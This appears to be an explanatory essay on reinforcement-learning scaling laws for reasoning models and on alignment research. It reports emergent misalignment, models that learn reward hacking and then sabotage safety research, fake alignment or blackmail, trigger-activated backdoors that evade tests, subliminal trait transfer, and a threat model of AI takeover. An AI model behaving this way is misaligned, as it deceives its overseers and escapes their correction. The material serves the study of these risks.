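OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose smoothly with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Accuracy also rose with test-time compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer a question. A developer can increase test-time compute by letting the model think for longer or make many attempts.

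| Model and method | AIME 2024 problems solved, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 1.8 |
| o1, one attempt | 11.1 |
| o1, most common answer among 64 attempts | 12.5 |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a learned scoring function | 13.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the new model. The rest came from extra attempts, which took a lot of compute. Extra attempts helped more where a program could check the answers. In the 2024 programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

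The forum post *o1 a technical primer* treats test-time scaling as an extension of Sutton's bitter lesson, since Sutton had recommended search as well as learning. OpenAI was more cautious, writing that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining and that it was still investigating them. It did not publish how it had trained o1.

DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. It made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without worked solutions. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team therefore began R1's training with thousands of readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on selected outputs and other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness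 and harmlessness. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 3.75 per cent of the compute for pretraining.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team, mostly at Meta, made the first large attempt to find a law for this stage. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of these problems and regularly had the model attempt each one 16 times. The share of right answers followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

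R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

In the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The later scores lay close to the prediction. This test was easier than it sounds, because on the fitted values (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900 hours) the model had already made 93 per cent of its eventual gain when the forecast began, and 98 per cent when it ended. A run with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also stayed close to its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, but it too had made about 90 per cent of its gain before its forecast began. By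 comparison, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss spanned a factor of up to ten thousand in compute.

The fit was more useful for choosing between formulas. A power law, the kind of formula used for pretraining, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to almost the same data, which would mean that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the team left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law gave 0.74, while the sigmoid still gave 0.645. A developer who kept using the pretraining type of formula at the new stage would therefore have been badly misled. Khatri and colleagues preferred the sigmoid because it fitted better and had worked for other scores with an upper limit, but they did not derive it from an account of how the model learns.

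Some changes raised the ceiling but slowed the model down at first:

| Set-up | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches look worse in a short trial, so a developer who picks whatever is ahead after 2,000 hours will choose wrongly. Fitting the whole curve helps avoid this mistake.

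The evidence is less clear for the details of the algorithm. When the team first tested changes one by one, calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The program that writes the attempts and the one that updates the model round numbers slightly differently, which disturbs training. A different loss function also raised the ceiling substantially, while changes in how the grades were normalized had little effect. But when the team removed ingredients one at a time from its finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, even without the 32-bit numbers or the better loss function. Mostly, the model just learned more slowly. So whether a setting affects the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. The paper's abstract also lists the selection of problems among the things that mainly affect speed, but one of its experiments found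 that dropping problems the model had mastered raised the ceiling.

As in pretraining, the law describes only runs that go well, and some recipes did not follow the curve for long. One modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many attempts hit the length limit.

### More laws in 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported smooth gains for a commercial model. The model's success rate on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and its accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. The length of its reasoning changed less regularly. Meta penalized long thinking, and on tests such as AIME the model first improved by thinking longer, then abruptly learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again.

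A developer also has to decide how to divide compute among problems per batch, attempts per problem and updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study this question in *IsoCompute Playbook*. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one series it stopped at 512, and even 2,048 attempts brought no further improvement. More attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions on hard ones. Penalties that keep the model close to its starting point and keep its output varied gave the best results on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that on school mathematics, 5 attempts per problem led to about the same final performance as 64, so the right number depends heavily on the task.

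The study that does most to connect the new stage with the old is Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human chess games, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Success after a given amount of reinforcement learning depended closely on the pretraining loss:

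success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, which was larger for models trained on more games. The models' ranking by pretraining loss correlated with their ranking after reinforcement learning at up to 0.99. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. If this holds for large models, the pretraining laws still matter to developers of reasoning models, though they have to find f and g through new experiments.

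Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on tasks unlike the training problems. They trained Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line to the results against the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to step 350. Over the first 200 steps the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, so a forecaster could not have known which to trust. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same ambiguity in pretraining.

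For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied scaling outside language models by training agents to play two video games. The raw score was hard to extrapolate. They had more success with Elo ratings, as used in chess, calculated by counting how often one agent outscored another on the same levels. In one game, Craftax, a larger model was ahead of a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. The team suspects that the agents first learned to fight, then partly gave it up when they found the way into a dungeon, which earned more reward. Swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model, which had played more for the same compute, did better for a while. The team doubts that a single law covers every task.

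| Study | What it forecast | Compute beyond the fitted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Problems like those in training | 2 to 2.8 times | Close |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Tests in mathematics, coding and planning | Almost 2 times | Reliable in mathematics, erratic elsewhere |
| Zheng and colleagues | Elo ratings in two games | 10 times | Win rates off by about 6 percentage points |
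| Zheng and colleagues | Elo ratings in two games | 100 times | Win rates about 11 points too high |

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Many people expected reinforcement learning to discover new ways of reasoning, as it had discovered new strategies in Go. A common way to test this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in a single attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

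1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise this figure for one attempt and lower it for many. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

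A base model might guess the right number if it tries often enough. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved, at least one chain of thought was sound. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They concluded that current methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and do not teach them new reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did teach it new reasoning.

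Later results partly contradict this. According to Khatri and colleagues, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on varied reasoning tasks and reported that it found solutions the base model could not. Cheng, Huang and colleagues mostly found the same pattern as Yue's team, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. On a coding test, adding programming problems to the training set reversed the effect of training.

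In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought correct moves with an initial probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it reinforced wrong moves too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) reports higher success at 256 attempts for three families of models. However, a teacher guided the models on problems near the limit of their ability, so the new reasoning may have come from the teacher.

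Meta reported that training improved Muse Spark's results with 16 attempts as well as with one, and inferred that training had not made the model's reasoning less diverse. This doesn't refute the finding by Yue's team, because their base models often overtook the trained ones only with far more than 16 attempts.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Suppose a base model uses the right strategy once in 100,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 100. With 1,024 attempts, the base model has about a 1 per cent chance of success, while the trained model is almost certain to succeed. A tester would report a new ability, although the base model already used the strategy on rare occasions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that such shifts among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. In their experiments, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses used an approach missing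 from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model never uses that approach.

An ability that takes 100,000 attempts to show up is practically useless to a user who asks once. But a forecaster who looks only at the curve for single attempts can miss that the model has lost the ability to solve some problems, because the curve can rise smoothly all the same.

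### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with rewards assigned at random, which gave it no information about which answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

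Shao's team attributed the gains to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, an update stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 1 per cent once it reaches 1.2 per cent. A token that starts at 90 per cent can never reach its limit, which would be 108 per cent. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, and this model tends to reason in the style of computer code.

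Others suspected that the model had seen the test during pretraining. When researchers gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8 per cent. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

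A third group replied that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. It adds that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which can shift the baseline from which researchers measure gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effect of rewards depended on how far pretraining had progressed. Early versions of a model hardly improved with any reward, and later ones improved with correct rewards. Midway through pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

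The studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules, so the question is still open. Memorized test problems probably explain a good part of the original result, since the gains shrank so much on newer problems, but they do not easily explain the gains in other model families. Researchers found through a control experiment that a rising curve on an old test does not show that the rewards caused the rise.

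### Is it worth the compute?

Reinforcement learning seems a wasteful way to learn. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token. In the procedure described above, it gets one grade, right or wrong, for an attempt that may be 14,000 tokens long, and that grade carries at most one bit of information. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, each grade carries about 0.01 bits on average. This is one reason developers start from a pretrained model, and one reason Shen and colleagues got little from reinforcement learning when they began it too early.

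Counting bits understates the grade's value, though, because the grade concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve. DeepSeek produced a strong reasoning model with less than 4 per cent as much compute as it had used for pretraining. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning was much higher and grew with the total, from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million.

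Because reinforcement learning started with so little compute, early progress also required less additional compute than later progress will. A developer in DeepSeek's position could multiply its reinforcement learning by ten and increase its total compute by only about a third. Another tenfold increase would take nearly four times as much compute as pretraining. Both increases would bring the same improvement if performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the second would bring less if performance follows a sigmoid and is near its ceiling.

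Developers can reduce the compute needed by using better methods and base models. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI's index shows no general slowdown between o1's release and November 2026, though it cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other causes.

### The same approach, or new laws every time?

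An optimist can say that the practical approach of measuring many runs and fitting a formula survived. Researchers had used it to find the pretraining laws, and about a year after o1 they had used it to find a usable curve for reinforcement learning. Khatri's team and Cheng and Xie's team together used about 520,000 GPU-hours, roughly five times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, though on newer chips. That is a lot for a university but not for a company that trains leading models.

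A sceptic can reply that the old laws did not predict even the shape of the new curve, and that the new curves are less dependable. Each applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. Khatri's team and Cheng and Huang's team both tested their forecasts for language models over less than a threefold increase in compute. Developers had also increased their spending on this stage tenfold before anyone published a way to forecast the results.

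Theory has begun to explain scaling curves, but only ones that people had already fitted. Cheng, Huang and colleagues derive both the sigmoid and the straight line from a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that each formula is accurate over a limited range, with an error that shrinks as the square of that range. This explains why both fit so well, but it does not help anyone choose between them, since any two smooth curves with the same height and slope at one point agree about that closely nearby. The result also does not predict the ceiling for a real model.

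The sceptic is right that a new kind of training needs new measurements, but developers have so far been able to afford them, as the optimist says. The first premise therefore holds for reinforcement learning in a weaker form, which is that gains are predictable over short ranges once someone has measured the particular set-up. Khatri and colleagues leave training on tasks with many rounds of interaction, such as those of AI agents, to future work. A developer can't use their curve to forecast the results of such training and has to start by running experiments.

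## Do alignment failures make understanding more urgent?

The last premise of the argument against theory was that ability is what matters. Few people would defend it in those words, since a developer who sells a capable model also wants it to do as it is told. What many developers do assume is that they can test a finished model for bad behaviour and train away whatever they find. People who want more understanding answer with an argument in four steps:

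1. Trained models sometimes behave harmfully in ways that nobody predicted.
2. Tests reveal such behaviour only if somebody thinks to look for it.
3. The more capable a model is, the more harm it can do.
4. Developers should therefore understand their models before they make them much more capable.

Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. The best evidence that it can surprise experts comes from experiments published since early 2025.

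### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests, as one would expect.

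The model's behaviour also changed outside programming. The team asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband consider a hitman. Another model, used to judge the answers, classed 20 per cent of them as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1 after the same training. The team called this broader change emergent misalignment.

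The team concluded from control experiments that the intention implied by the training examples mattered, not insecure code alone. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become broadly malicious.

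A result like this can seem predictable once someone has explained it, so before publication the team asked researchers to rate how surprising each of a long list of possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual findings as highly surprising. In the article's supplement, the team writes that, as far as it knows, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

The contrast with the controls is more informative than the exact rates, because the same judge graded the controls too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Betley and colleagues also chose questions likely to bring out the effect, and they say that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

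### Learning to cheat

Nobody outside a laboratory would deliberately train an assistant to write insecure code without telling the user. But a model trained on grades from a program, as reasoning models are, may learn to get the grade without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Researchers had listed this as an AI safety problem by 2016, so the cheating itself was no surprise.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They trained models on programming tasks with graders that could be fooled. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The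 model still cheated, but it did not become misaligned in other ways. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and it follows the same logic as the class on computer security.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model of 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. The models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail people or to frame a colleague for breaking the law. Those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

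This independent replication makes it more credible that misalignment spreads from reward hacking, though not every group has found the same thing. Satvik Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. OpenAI trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, and the model became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

### A trait hidden in numbers

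The third surprise is the best case of simple theory explaining a safety finding. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model (the teacher) a preference for owls and used it to generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a second model (the student) on the rest. The student acquired the same preference, an effect Cloud's team called subliminal learning. A teacher can also pass on misalignment this way, which matters because developers often train models on the output of other models.

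Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same parameters, and that the teacher's training changes them by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one training step with learning rate η to match those outputs, measured by the squared difference, its own parameters change by

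Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

To find out whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. Unless the product is zero, it moves at least slightly towards the teacher. If the teacher's own change was a small gradient descent step on its loss, the student's step also lowers that loss.

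A model with two weights shows why unrelated data are enough to pass on a trait. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Training raises the teacher's w₁ to 1, which is its trait, while the student's weights are still 0. On the input (0.5, 0.8) the teacher's output is 0.5, so the student's correction is proportional to 0.5 × (0.5, 0.8) = (0.25, 0.40). On (−0.5, 0.8) the teacher's output is −0.5, so the correction is proportional to −0.5 × (−0.5, 0.8) = (0.25, −0.40). The first weight rises both times and the changes to the second cancel, so random inputs move the student's weights toward the teacher's.

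The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the mechanism lasts. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy just those three outputs, using only images of random noise. The student classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On 78 per cent of the steps, its updates pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, the student copied the outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent.

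The theory also indicates where it should fail. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that students learned more as the teacher moved further from their common starting point, up to the distance at which the approximation behind the theorem broke down. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the same digit experiment with a kernel like the one theorists had used for very wide networks. The kernel describes how an update on random noise changes the prediction for a digit.

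The theorem is only part of the answer for language models. Cloud's team saw no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that transfer might require shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models and many training settings. They counted how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student.

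| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is much weaker without one, which is roughly what someone who knew the theorem would have guessed. The frequencies of the teacher's numbers are a simpler channel, absent from the theorem. In these models, numbers drawn at random with those frequencies still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference.

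Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights (called LoRA, a common way to save money), not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt, close to the original 9 per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect from training all the weights of three larger models. Tang and colleagues did get transfer by training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

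Still, the theorem implies that filtering bad content out of a teacher's text does not make the text safe, and that the danger is greatest when the student starts from the same model as the teacher. But nobody could have used the theorem as an advance warning, because it was published together with the experiment it explains.

### What the tests missed

These experiments also show how a test can miss misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Some models that had seemed normal also gave misaligned answers when the team asked them to reply in the format of computer code, which resembled their training data.

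Asking a model about its views can also mislead. Jose and Stastny tried to break the link between cheating and misalignment in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They then questioned the model in several ways, argued with it and had it judge examples of cheating. It expressed approval of reward hacking in all these tests. Yet after it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents had strengthened the link instead.

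Tests find mostly what testers look for, but the same is true of most inspections, and developers can respond by testing more widely. The argument for understanding also depends on the claim that people who look inside a model can find faults that tests of its behaviour miss.

### The toxic persona

Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of a large stock, in this case 2.1 million. They then worked in stages:

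- They ran both versions of the model on the same 44 questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
- They added each feature artificially to the original model, and subtracted it from the misaligned ones, to find out which features actually change behaviour. Ten stood out.
- They looked up the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and the villains of stories. Adding it made the normal model talk like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Several other features were related to sarcasm. The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it, and that character behaves badly in other situations too.

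Later work supports this picture. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of such directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

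For a developer, the most useful finding is that the persona feature can give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. The persona feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the usual test. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which had scored zero on that test too.

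This is evidence that looking inside a model can reveal something that tests miss, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, could produce it easily and had a set of questions that brought it out. They were also comparing two versions of a model separated by a short period of training. They point out that an auditor of a new commercial model would have none of these advantages.

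### Which kind of understanding would have helped?

Even very tight generalization bounds would not have helped, because they cover only new examples of the same sort as the training data. The insecure-code model behaved as trained on such examples, but gave misaligned answers to questions on unrelated subjects, such as husbands and world government.

A predictive theory of training could in principle help developers, who want to know what a dataset will do to a model before they use it. The theorem on subliminal learning is a small piece of such a theory. It gives the direction in which the student moves, but not how far, or whether the result will be a liking for owls or something dangerous. Forecasting is also possible without a theory. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activity that particular questions caused in a model before fine-tuning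 to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

Mechanistic explanation has helped most so far, and it has produced a rough rule for prediction. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would behave elsewhere. The rule fits the control experiments well, since someone who writes flawed code for a security class is a teacher, not a saboteur. It fits Jose and Stastny's invented documents less well, because it implies that a model that regards cheating as a public service should have stayed harmless. The rule is therefore a helpful guess, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the explanation for narrow training's broad effects as contested.

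Theories of training are a long way from explaining behaviour of this kind. The theories of scaling and of wide networks deal with losses, learning rates and curvature, and none of these quantities distinguishes a model acting as a teacher from one acting as a saboteur. Someone who wanted only to prevent emergent misalignment would be wise to spend the next year studying features and running experiments rather than working on the theory of infinitely wide networks.

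### An MRI for models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known plea for this sort of understanding in April 2025. *The Urgency of Interpretability* argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. If developers can't see how a model works, they can't predict harmful behaviour, rule it out, or find strong evidence that the danger is real. Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power before its release.

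Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His claim is compatible with LeCun's list of machines that worked before anyone had a theory of them, because the two are talking about different kinds of understanding. The builders of early steam engines had no theory of thermodynamics, but they had a mechanistic explanation of their engines, since they had put in every valve and knew what it was for. Developers of language models started with neither, so their position is worse than LeCun's comparison suggests.

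It is less clear whether researchers can develop such a scan in time. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027, while Amodei was confident that it would do so within five to ten years. He described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and others had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, though it also means that the tools were not indispensable.

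Other researchers set more modest goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done worse than much simpler classifiers at recognizing harmful requests. By the end of the year, the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now picks concrete safety problems, tries the simplest method first, even if that is just reading the model's chain of thought, and measures whether the method works. At OpenAI, however, Wang and colleagues got results faster with sparse autoencoders than with simpler techniques. It is still unclear whether a full account of a model's workings is possible, but researchers like Nanda are betting that safety doesn't require one.

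### How far experiment gets without theory

There is a good case that experiment can fix alignment failures without theory. Experimenters discovered emergent misalignment and found most of the remedies. Wang's team took the model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, which eliminated almost all of its misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Neither remedy requires anyone to know about persona features. Jose and Stastny used ordinary engineering to repair the faulty graders so that they no longer rewarded cheating, and the models did not become misaligned in the first place.

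These successes all depended on somebody having already noticed the problem. A developer can train a fault away once a test has revealed it, and repair a grader once someone has seen how the model exploits it. The remedies may also fail in ways that nobody can explain, as inoculation prompting did for Golechha's team. Wang and colleagues warn that as models become more capable than people, it may become impossible to tell whether a solution is genuine. Developers would then reward cheating without knowing it.

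So the disagreement depends largely on whether future failures will be as easy to see as these were. Emergent misalignment is easy to see, since affected models do things like praise Nazis. Some evidence suggests that it gets stronger as models become more capable. Betley and colleagues found almost none in GPT-4o-mini, and studies of open models found more of it in larger models, except in Google's Gemma family. But all these models had received deliberately harmful training, so the trend does not show that ordinary models become more malicious as they grow. Hardly anyone disputes that a hidden fault could do more damage in a more capable model.

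### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano made the starkest version of the safety argument in November 2026. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. He had also recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened a series of three lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent.

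The warning rests on two judgements. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year unless companies slow down. He also thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, under control.

The experiments on reward hacking partly support the second judgement. They show that models learn to cheat and that cheating can spread to other kinds of bad behaviour, but they do not show a model pursuing a plan to take power. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as scattered and not directed at any goal, unlike the systems Christiano fears. His percentages are an experienced researcher's estimates, and nobody can check them against a record of similar cases.

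Christiano accepts much of the case for experiment. He expects repairing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, but he does not ask them to wait for a theory of deep learning.

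## How did theorists change what they work on?

Lawrence Chan began studying deep learning as an undergraduate in early 2016. As Chan recalls in *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, theorists were then mainly trying to derive generalization bounds by extending statistical learning theory to neural networks, and they were cautiously optimistic. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues published the random-label experiment that undermined this project. Some theorists kept improving the bounds, but many turned to other questions.

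Simon and colleagues describe the change as a shift from mathematics to science. Early theorists asked which functions a network can represent, and classical learning theorists asked when a model that fits a finite sample will do well on new data. More recently, theorists have asked how training proceeds, what structure real data have, and what a network represents internally.

Theorists also changed how they judge their results. A worst-case theorem needs only a valid proof, even if no real network satisfies its assumptions, but a prediction about typical networks has to agree with experiments. A theorist may therefore accept a rough derivation if its predictions match the measurements. Optimization theory had badly needed this standard, because its usual proofs that gradient descent converges assume that the curvature of the loss stays below the stability threshold of 2/η, where η is the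 learning rate. In real networks, the curvature often hovers around that threshold while the weights oscillate.

### The average path of a bouncing network

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) stopped trying to follow every oscillation in training and looked instead for an equation that describes the network's average path. They called this equation a central flow.

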